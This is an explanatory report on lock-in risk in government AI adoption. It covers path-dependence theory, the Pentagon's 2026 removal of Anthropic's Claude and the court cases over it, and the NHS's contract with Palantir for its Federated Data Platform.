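# Lock-in risk when governments adopt AI, and how to assess it

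## What lock-in is and how government decisions cause it

Lock-in occurs when a decision is very likely to persist because undoing it has become too costly, too slow or impossible for those entitled to undo it. In a democracy, those people are later governments, legislatures and courts, and voters through elections. The term comes from the economics of technology, where it describes a market that stays with one product or standard after a better one has appeared. Public authorities can also become locked in. A ministry that runs its benefit payments on one company's software, or a parliament that gives the police a new power, leaves its successors with both the decision and the difficulty of changing it. Governments now face many such choices about artificial intelligence (AI), and must make them without knowing what the technology will be able to do in five years or what it will cost.

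### Lock-in and mere persistence

A policy is locked in if the people entitled to end it could not do so without more expense or disruption than they could bear. A policy's age is weak evidence of this. A town may run a public library for a century without being locked in, because every new council wants one. A ministry may be locked into a records system after twenty years in which three ministers in a row wanted to replace it and could not.

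Some definitions of lock-in deliberately avoid distinguishing between what a civilisation cannot change and what it does not want to change. Lukas Finnveden, who studies risks from advanced AI, told the newsletter Future Matters in 2023 that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. "Probably" refers to what a well-informed and reasonable observer would believe, so being convinced that something is locked in does not make it so. Finnveden avoided the philosopher Toby Ord's earlier definition, that something is locked in if it is almost impossible to change, because it draws that distinction. He had in mind a future in which people build AI systems with fixed preferences and hand institutions over to them, where the distinction means little. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such institutions could pursue the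 same values for millions of years.

Ord's distinction is still necessary for an elected government, since the system is working if a majority keeps a law because it likes the law. The useful part of Finnveden's account is the informed observer, who gives the word "likely" a meaning that does not depend on the government's own opinion of its freedom.

"A very long time" also needs a number before anyone can check a claim of lock-in. One way to set it is to pick a feature, a start date and a much later end date, and to call the feature locked in if it stays constant between those dates, within error bounds fixed beforehand. The bounds matter because ministries rename programmes and move them between departments. If a face-recognition system gets a new name and a new contractor but searches the same database for the same police force, it is still in place.

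A public authority needs to assess lock-in over a period such as one or two electoral terms, or roughly four to ten years, which is much shorter than the centuries or more considered by people who worry about the far future. The democratic test is whether a government elected on a promise to end a programme can end it before the next election. Contracts and budgets run on about the same scale, so an auditor can later check whether a forecast of lock-in came true. However, such a short horizon can miss a dependency that grows a little in each term and looks reversible every time. With that reservation, a workable definition is that a decision is locked in over ten years if an informed observer would expect it to survive that long even under governments that wanted to end it.

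Some lock-in is intended and useful. People write rights into constitutions so that a passing majority cannot easily remove them. Lock-in to common standards can be useful too. *Path Dependence*, an economic-history survey, reports that railway companies gain from sharing a track gauge because trains can run between networks, and that new lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they join, even where the engineers favoured another. A country would be worse off if it could change its gauge every few years.

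### Path dependence

Path dependence is the process by which early choices make it harder to change course later. Lock-in is a state that this process can produce, but the process can also run for a long time without producing it.

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard, which comes from the economic historian Paul David. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on where it ends. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent the next six years rearranging the keys so that the typebars would jam less often. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker, largely finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters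 that had no typebars to jam, some with a layout that put the ten most useful letters in one row.

David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Typists' skills and offices' machines were useful only if they matched. Each additional QWERTY typist therefore gave offices slightly more reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each additional machine gave typists slightly more reason to learn QWERTY. Relearning was expensive for typists, while manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry had settled on QWERTY, even though the original engineering reason for the layout was disappearing.

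In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur models lock-in mathematically. He imagines two technologies, A and B, and adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it, because use brings experience and improvement.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose public agencies are choosing between two case-management systems. To an agency that leans towards B, system B is worth 10 points at the start and A is worth 8; for an agency that leans towards A the values are reversed. Each earlier adopter adds half a point to a system's value. A B-leaning agency then compares

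- A: 8 + 0.5 × (agencies already using A)
- B: 10 + 0.5 × (agencies already using B)

and it prefers A as soon as A's lead exceeds 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 agencies. Until then everyone follows their own taste, and the lead wanders up and down like a running count of coin tosses. Once either system is five ahead, all later agencies choose it, including those that would have liked the other one better. With these numbers that happens after 25 choices on average, and each system is equally likely to win.

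The cost of changing course afterwards matters most for governments. Suppose A reaches its lead of five at 15 agencies to 10. The next B-leaning agency prefers A by only half a point, so a small subsidy would bring it back to B. If 75 more agencies then join A, making the count 90 to 10, a B-leaning agency values A at 53 and B at 15, and the subsidy needed to tip it grows from half a point to 38. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift such an outcome, and that the winner need not be the more efficient technology. If B would have improved faster than A with use, the agencies can all end up worse off than if they had all chosen B, even though each chose sensibly at the time.

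Arthur's simple model assumes that adopters cannot wait and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Real suppliers own their products and set the prices, and a supplier who understands that early adoption encourages later adoption has a reason to sell cheaply at the start.

Lock-in does not depend on machines. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) applies the idea to organisations. People in an organisation can coordinate without constant orders because past experience has taught them what to expect of each other. The channels and codes they use to pass information resemble long-lived equipment. A tax office's file numbers and its usual ways of referring cases would be such codes, and a new government that wants to reorganise the office has to replace them as well as the computers.

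### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

The keyboard story has had persistent critics. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) argues that saying the past influences the future means only that some things are durable, whereas saying we are "locked in" to choices that no longer suit us is a much bigger claim. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this distinction precise in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* by separating three degrees of path dependence.

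- First degree: an early choice persists and does no harm. A factory's power system may govern its operations for decades, and the people who installed it may have taken that fully into account.
- Second degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. The result is regrettable and costly to change, and no one made an avoidable mistake.
- Third degree: a better arrangement was feasible, people knew enough to see it, and they still did not get it. The error is, or once was, remediable.

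Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the three degrees of path dependence with home video recorders, where the VHS format beat Betamax. If the formats were equally good, the VHS win was first-degree path dependence. It would have been second-degree if Betamax had later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee. Third-degree path dependence would require something like a group of buyers who all already preferred Betamax but didn't know that the others did too. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was notably inferior. Only the third degree is a market failure, and they think writers on the subject often support claims of it with evidence that only makes the weaker claims plausible.

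In David's account, QWERTY is a third-degree case. He repeated a report that in US Navy experiments of the 1940s, retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. If that were right, employers everywhere were passing up an easy profit. David's explanation was that a firm gains little by paying for a skill that typists can take to their next job. This explanation looks weak if the payback takes only ten days, since most typists stay longer than that. Liebowitz and Margolis call the whole case highly problematic, citing their own earlier research. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to the needs of their users. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, held to his position and judged the three-degree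 scheme to be of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy.

The critics seem to be right that QWERTY is poor evidence that markets stay stuck with mistakes they could profitably fix. But the process that David and Arthur described is still real, because even Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two weaker forms are very common.

It is less clear how much of the objection applies to governments. It assumes that people can profit from correcting errors, but few can profit from correcting a ministry's. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and concede that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". They add that in law, where courts follow precedent, the absence of path dependence, rather than its presence, needs a special argument.

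Second-degree path dependence also looks different from inside a government. An economist can set it aside because nobody made a mistake. But a ministry that buys an AI system knows it cannot foresee the next five years, and it can pay in advance for a way out (the value of that exit is the system's option value). Its later regret, even if unforeseeable, therefore depends partly on how it wrote the contract. Governments should still keep Liebowitz and Margolis's test of remediability. Because a complaint about lock-in may only be a complaint that good systems are expensive, anyone who says that an authority is stuck with an inferior system should be able to name a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering the change.

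### What makes a public decision hard to undo

**Switching costs** are the money, time, lost performance and retraining involved in replacing a system or supplier. Suppose a system costs $2 million a year more to run than its rival, and replacing it would cost $12 million. Ignoring interest, the switch would take six years to pay for itself, so a minister facing an election in four years would bear the cost and leave the net savings to someone else. When switching costs come from one supplier's code, data formats, infrastructure or expertise, the result is vendor lock-in. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that when several bodies use the same system, staying with it can be the best choice for each one alone, even though all of them would gain by moving together.

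**Loss of in-house skill** makes it hard even to estimate those costs. In 2004 the US Air Force turned to Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation for software to transform its logistics. It cancelled the programme after spending about a billion dollars over eight years. Can We Still Govern?, a newsletter on public administration, contrasts two inquiries into the failure. A Senate report faulted the Air Force for neglecting principles that had worked in private business. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Pentagon, found that the deepest cause was buyers who "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying". It also thought it possible that nobody in the world knew how long the system would take or what it would cost, so more expert buyers might have failed too.

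The Air Force did get out, so its logistics system is not a case of lock-in, but it shows a weakness that leads to lock-in. An organisation that cannot judge what it is buying may need years to discover that it should stop. If the product had worked tolerably well, the Air Force would have had no good way to tell what leaving would involve, and it would have had fewer people who knew with each year that outsiders ran the system.

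**Other systems and users come to depend on the decision.** David's point about typists and machines applies to governments too. Once hospitals send their records to a national database, and pension offices and the police have built their own procedures on it, the ministry that owns the database can no longer switch it off alone. It has to move everyone or persuade them to move. Those who depend on the database may have had no say in the original choice, and often no one has a full list of them.

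**Beneficiaries defend the decision.** Suppliers have the most obvious motive. According to the newsletter Can We Still Govern?, the data-analysis company Palantir has twice fought the US government to make it use proprietary software instead of developing its own. The newsletter also cites ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft offered agencies heavily discounted security services to deepen their dependence on its cloud. By Arthur's arithmetic, a supplier gains from such an early discount. The newsletter argues for more work inside government, and its examples support that argument, but lobbying and price cuts are also ways of competing. Officials can benefit too. A unit that exists to run a programme will seldom recommend closing it, and a police force that has solved cases with a new tool will truthfully say so when the tool comes up for renewal.

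**Legal defaults** determine who has to act to keep or end an arrangement. If a power continues until parliament repeals it, its opponents must find the time and the votes to end it. A sunset clause, which ends a power or programme on a set date unless parliament renews it, puts that burden on the supporters. A break clause has some of the same effect by letting the buyer leave at a set point before the contract ends. Defaults can also favour buying software over building it in-house. According to the newsletter, US laws from the Clinton years gave commercial vendors very favourable terms and established that agencies should consider outsourcing any function outside a narrow class of "inherently governmental" ones.

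The last item is the **weakening of correction mechanisms**, which are institutions or procedures that can undo a decision, such as a court, a legislature, an election, an auditor or a free press. High switching costs, lost skills, dependent users, lobbying and awkward defaults all make a decision harder to reverse, but a determined government can still reverse it, and doing so may become easier when a contract ends or a cheaper rival appears. Weakening a correction mechanism leaves fewer people who could decide on a reversal. If a government uses a surveillance system to identify journalists' sources, for example, the press finds out less about that system and about everything else the government does. A later fall in switching costs does not repair this damage. It also affects unrelated decisions, because the same courts and newspapers oversee all of them.

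The definition of lock-in distinguishes a policy that people want from one they cannot stop. This assumes that people can find out what the policy does and say what they think of it. If a decision has itself reduced that ability, public acceptance is much weaker evidence that the policy is popular rather than locked in. Finnveden's doubt about separating "cannot" from "will not" then applies to ordinary governments, even when no advanced AI is involved.

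### Four kinds of decision

Four kinds of government decision bring these mechanisms into play especially often.

- Surveillance: the state acquires a standing ability to watch or identify people, for example through software that analyses the images from street cameras.
- Emergency powers: the executive gains authority to act without the usual consent or review, on the ground that a crisis requires it.
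- Centralisation: records or authority that many separate bodies used to hold pass to a single one.
- Technology dependency: a public service comes to need a product that an outside supplier controls.

One decision can belong to several of these kinds at once. A national identity database that a contractor runs and the police may search centralises records, creates a dependency and extends surveillance. The importance of each mechanism is likely to vary by kind. Technology dependency works mainly through switching costs and lost skill, so money and time can usually undo it. Surveillance and emergency powers are often technically easy to end, but the greater danger is that they can be used against the people who would have to order that.

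## Removing Claude from the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, the company Anthropic's large language model (a system that produces text and computer code in reply to written instructions). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. The department had used Claude since 2024, and for much of that time Claude was the only large language model known to run on its classified networks. The order therefore became a test of how hard it is for a government to leave an AI supplier at short notice.

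### From contract to ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

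In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department-wide platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, observed that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security. The second threat also suggests how much the department thought it needed Claude.

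Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies already using them, such as the Department of Defense, six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth repeated the six-month limit and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

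News reports give several dates for the supply-chain-risk designation because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received his letter, also dated 3 March, the next day. An official told Bloomberg about the notice on 5 March (Manson and Eastland, *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*). The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The California court dates that memorandum to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later appeals ruling, gives 6 March. The deadline was 27 August under Hegseth's announcement and 1 or 2 September under the memorandum.

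### Two kinds of dependence

The department held that a supplier must not limit lawful military use. A defence official told Bloomberg that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability. On this view, elected governments and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that can refuse one lawful use could later refuse others. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave two examples. He said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to it.

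Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that Anthropic considered its two limits narrow and said they had not affected any government mission. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected because he thought that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude.

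The two sides were worried about different kinds of dependence. The department did not want to need a supplier's consent, a problem it can solve with a second supplier or a different contract. Amodei was worried about officials relying on the model itself in work where a mistake can kill someone or where the law gives citizens little protection. Changing suppliers does not solve that problem, because rival models make mistakes too. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A new contract without limits on use would therefore free the department from needing a supplier's consent, but it would also make it easier for officials to become dependent on the model. The department has a good reply, which is that legislatures and courts should set such limits, not vendors. That settles who should decide but does not address what happens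 while the law is out of date.

The litigation also revealed a form of dependence specific to language models. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it could not, because an installed model does not change and the company cannot access it. The government then shifted its argument to the versions Anthropic had yet to deliver, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted this. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The supplier cannot switch off a model it has already delivered, but rivals soon overtake an old model, so a buyer who wants to keep up needs the supplier's goodwill for each new version.

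### The layers of switching cost

Swapping one model for another is the quickest part of leaving a vendor. The subheading of Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* gives the time as "minutes", but the article's source, a person close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, said only that the swap was simple.

Civilian agencies showed that a government can stop using a model quickly when little else depends on it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. In court, the agencies described this as routine management of "optional AI models". Lin rejected that as a legal defence, but "optional" is a fair technical description of a chatbot that staff can do without.

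A replacement for Claude must pass security reviews before it can be used on classified networks. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Saunders has helped the military adopt AI chatbots, but he cited no particular cases. An anonymous contractor in the same report said only that recertification could take months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on classified networks takes "months and months and months".

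The department would have paid some of this cost even if it had stayed with Claude. Anthropic cannot patch an installed Claude model and has to train a new one to replace it, and the California court found that cloud providers and the department test every new version before approving it. The added cost of switching is therefore the cost of certifying a rival's model minus the cost of certifying the next Claude. Neither Saunders nor the other contractor subtracted the cost of certifying the next Claude, so their figures probably overstate the added cost of switching.

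The effort needed to rebuild the tools and workflows around the model is harder to estimate. The most important example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and targeting. Analysts use Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, and they passed these to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Two people told Reuters that Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers expected to lose the agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of tasks) they had made to sift large amounts of data. One official said staff were already doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Excel.

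Anyone rebuilding these things first had to find them. The department did not tell its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic until it had decided to leave. The Department of Health and Human Services asked its staff to "understand dependencies" on 2 March, three days after the president's order. An up-to-date list of where each model is used takes little effort to keep and would have saved both departments time.

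The last layer is the users. People who have worked with a model for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust machines too much), worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the problem to be worst early on but did not say how long that period would last. People who had built the most elaborate workflows would be most affected, and they were presumably also getting the most out of Claude.

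Reports conflict on how well the replacements work. One contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The contractor was unhappy about the ban, which Michael had argued for. The models also changed between the two statements, so both may have been right when they spoke.

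### What happened when the six months ended

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the department's demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, after protests from the public and inside the company. The department also signed contracts with Google and xAI. More than three months later, it was still testing all three companies' models as substitutes for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

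The department missed its deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

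MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* gives a different account, from several people familiar with the department's work. They told the BBC that in the week before the statement, staff were still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that staff had used it there for intelligence work, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven. Michael had a reason to report success, and he did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, and readers cannot check most of the sources' names or interests. The safest reading is that leaving took at least seven months.

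Seven months is much less than Saunders's figure of 12 to 18. He may have had ordinary procedure in mind, while the department was acting on a presidential order. It may have shortened its reviews, or some of the new models may already have passed part of them. Michael's reported remarks don't make clear what happened. Other authorities can hope to move as quickly if the department was simply efficient, but if it skipped checks, it saved time by accepting a risk that has not yet materialized.

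Other circumstances made the exit slower than it had to be. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. None of this delay was technical, and a planned exit at the end of a contract would have involved less of it. The 220 days are therefore a poor guide to how long a voluntary exit would take, because this one was forced, took place during a war, and was carried out by an organisation whose staff partly expected the order to lapse.

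The department was not locked in to Claude in the sense of being unable to leave. It is less certain that it could easily bear the cost, which Saunders called "substantial", because neither Saunders nor Michael gave a figure. The department also had advantages that most public bodies lack, including a very large budget and three rival companies that wanted its business, and it had used Claude for only about two years. A city council that has run its benefits office on one model for ten years could not assume it could leave in seven months.

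In September, Michael said the mistake was being "solely reliant on one model". He said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading model changes from month to month. He is probably right, but having several suppliers helps only if work can move between them. If one team builds its agents around ChatGPT and another around Grok, each will still have to rebuild them when its model has to be replaced.

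An agency that avoids connecting a model to its other software can leave easily, but it gives up much of the benefit of having the model. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official attributed this to the limits of GenAI.mil rather than the quality of the government's models. GenAI.mil gave staff no way to connect other software to a model, build agents or use AI inside their email. These connections make a model productive, but they are also what Palantir had to rebuild in Maven.

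### The litigation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the president's ban and one of the designations on 26 March. Her order did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

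Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months to the day after the ban. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the second, broader law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk even with good intentions, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In Bot Mutiny's account, she also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the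 same designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only Defense Department work, so other federal agencies may still use Claude.

The D.C. Circuit also had to consider whether the department should have tried a milder measure. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. In effect, the majority treated the difficulty of finding out where Claude was in use as a reason to remove it everywhere.

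Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would restore Anthropic's right to compete for the department's work, but it would not require the department to bring Claude back, since Lin wrote that the department may choose its own supplier. The department had moved most of its classified work before either court gave its final ruling, and to return to Claude it would have to pay many of the same switching costs again.

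## Palantir in British public services

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) depends on Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on US military networks, for the platform that connects its hospitals' data. This dependence is broader than that of the Pentagon, which had to replace a language model and whatever its contractors had built around it. Palantir entered two British public services during emergencies and at first charged almost nothing for either. The housing ministry has since replaced it in Homes for Ukraine, the scheme that matched Ukrainian refugees with British hosts. Ministers announced on 16 November 2026 that Palantir would stay in the NHS until March 2029.

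### Homes for Ukraine

Palantir supplied the scheme's data system free when the scheme opened in 2022. Two paid renewals followed, reportedly worth £4.5 million and £5.5 million, and by September 2025 the ministry had reportedly switched to its own system. Preet Kaur Gill, then the health minister responsible for the NHS platform, confirmed the exit to the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The newsletter writer europeanpowell adds in *One end date is not an exit* that the ministry claims to have saved millions. A fair estimate of the savings would have to account for what the ministry spent on building the replacement.

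Gill used the exit to argue that the government is not locked in to Palantir. The exit shows that a department can replace Palantir's software, and that starting for free need not lead to a permanent contract. But in Arthur's model of lock-in, changing course gets harder as more others join, and Homes for Ukraine was a single ministry's emergency scheme. The other British exits that europeanpowell lists also look small. Five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial, and the Cabinet Office dropped a tool for tracking flows across the border.

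By contrast, the same newsletter relays a press report that Britain's grid operator awarded Palantir a contract without a competition, reportedly saying that its critical processes now rely too heavily on the company to hold one. The report is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the operator did not find out whether another company could do the work because it already depended on Palantir.

### From £1 to £330 million

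In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Palantir took on work for the NHS for £1. Hindustan Times' *Why everybody hates Palantir* describes the job as matching patients to ventilators. The MP Calum Miller, in the debate in Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), called it a trial of the company's data collection services. The pandemic systems gave officials a better national picture of the health service than they had ever had. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the Health and Social Care Committee that this was probably part of the appeal of a permanent platform.

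NHS England, which runs the service nationally, awarded the contract for the Federated Data Platform in November 2023. The winner was a consortium led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC and two smaller partners (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The contract is usually valued at up to £330 million over seven years, but Martin Wrigley, an MP who has studied its terms, put it near £500 million in an April debate (Hansard, 2026).

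The Federated Data Platform runs on top of the systems hospitals already have. A hospital may keep its theatre bookings in one system and its waiting list in another, and the platform lets staff see both together. Each NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals or other services) has its own copy. So does each integrated care board, which plans and pays for care in its area. NHS England runs a separate national copy.

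Ben Coleman, a Labour MP on the health committee, thinks the cheap start was deliberate. He told Gill that Palantir bids low, gives away a lot of free advice, wins the contract and then has its customer locked in. But NHS England held an open competition that took more than 15 months, and Gill said officials had looked for capable British companies and found none. Both accounts could be true, because a company that has already run a national health data system knows what the buyer wants and may win a fair contest as a result. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the committee that Palantir will by now have learned a huge amount about how the NHS works. He wanted the NHS to find a way to keep some of that knowledge, since taxpayers had paid for it.

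### Use, benefits and cost

By June 2026, 139 trusts were "live" on the platform and 170 had signed up, along with 35 of the 36 integrated care boards. Lock-in depends on how many of them rely on it. Democracy for Sale used freedom of information law to obtain figures on a suite of apps that Palantir had built for clinical problems (*Ditch Palantir's £330m NHS contract, MPs and campaigners tell Burnham*). Of the 139 live trusts, 54 had not logged in to any of the apps. Another 46 had used only one of the eight covered, and several trusts averaged two users a week. A trust that hardly uses the software could give it up with little trouble, though these trusts may still benefit from other parts of the platform.

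Other parts of the NHS would find it much harder. Ayub Bhayat, who is in charge of the platform at NHS England, said the NHS had used it to set up a meningitis B vaccination programme and was running its Covid and flu vaccinations on it. Some hospitals use it to schedule operations and discharge patients. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of Greater Manchester's care board, said the organisations most at risk of lock-in were those that had very little before and were building from scratch. They have also gained the most. His board assembled its system from separate components and can replace one without disturbing the others.

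NHS England defends the platform by saying that it already works. Gill said it had helped 100,000 patients to have procedures, and Bhayat said that 94,000 had benefited from its cancer tool. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of both NHS England and the health department, said that most hospitals have nothing as good.

The evidence for these benefits is weak, mainly because nobody knows what would have happened without the platform. Scobie made this point to the committee. Hennessy gave the example of staff using the platform to remove people who have died or already been treated from a waiting list, which shortens the list but does not mean the remaining patients are seen sooner. According to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*, the official statistics regulator found in July that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence to claim that the platform had directly caused improvements.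 NHS England credits the discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, while the Health Foundation, another think-tank, found no noticeable improvement compared with hospitals that did not use it.

The official forecasts have also worsened. A minister told MPs in April 2026 that the platform could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*, an opinion article by a software company's security chief, cites revised estimates from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, which monitors large government projects. The estimated lifetime cost is £1.1 billion and the estimated benefits are £808 million, a loss of £292 million.

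Even if those estimates are right, they do not settle whether the NHS should leave. The NHS has already spent part of the £1.1 billion and would not get it back by changing supplier. A minister deciding in 2026 needed to compare the remaining costs and benefits of staying with those of moving, which the lifetime totals don't show separately. The total is also more than three times the figure usually given for Palantir's contract, so most of the money presumably goes on other things. Some of that spending, such as on cleaning up hospital records, would be useful under any supplier.

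### What the NHS could take with it

*Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, names vendor lock-in as one of four barriers to better digital services. The committee found that the public sector depends on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government is "worryingly comfortable" with this. In the accompanying announcement, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), it called Palantir the most concerning example. It urged ministers to use the 2027 break clause in Palantir's NHS contract and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. The committee also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The health committee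 separately recommended that ministers let the contract lapse.

In its October reply, the government agreed to develop a strategy for ending vendor lock-in, with more open standards and more in-house capacity, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government would not say whether it would use the break clause.

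NHS England and Palantir say the contract already protects against lock-in. Bhayat told the health committee that the NHS owns the intellectual property in the tools and the "canonical data model", an agreed way of recording things such as dates, beds and procedures so that every trust's data fits together. He said all of it could be transferred to a new supplier.

That is a real protection, and Hennessy praised the data model as a critical step, but he compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has its own safe-deposit box and uses the vault's tools to make what it keeps there. A trust that changes banks can take the contents but has to leave the tools, and it may never have fully understood how they worked. Shadbolt was concerned about the description of hospital workflows that NHS staff and Palantir's engineers had built together. He advised MPs to get a warranty that the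 data model contains none of the supplier's intellectual property. Wrigley said this was the first contract he had seen that deals with "know-how", all of which it assigns to Palantir.

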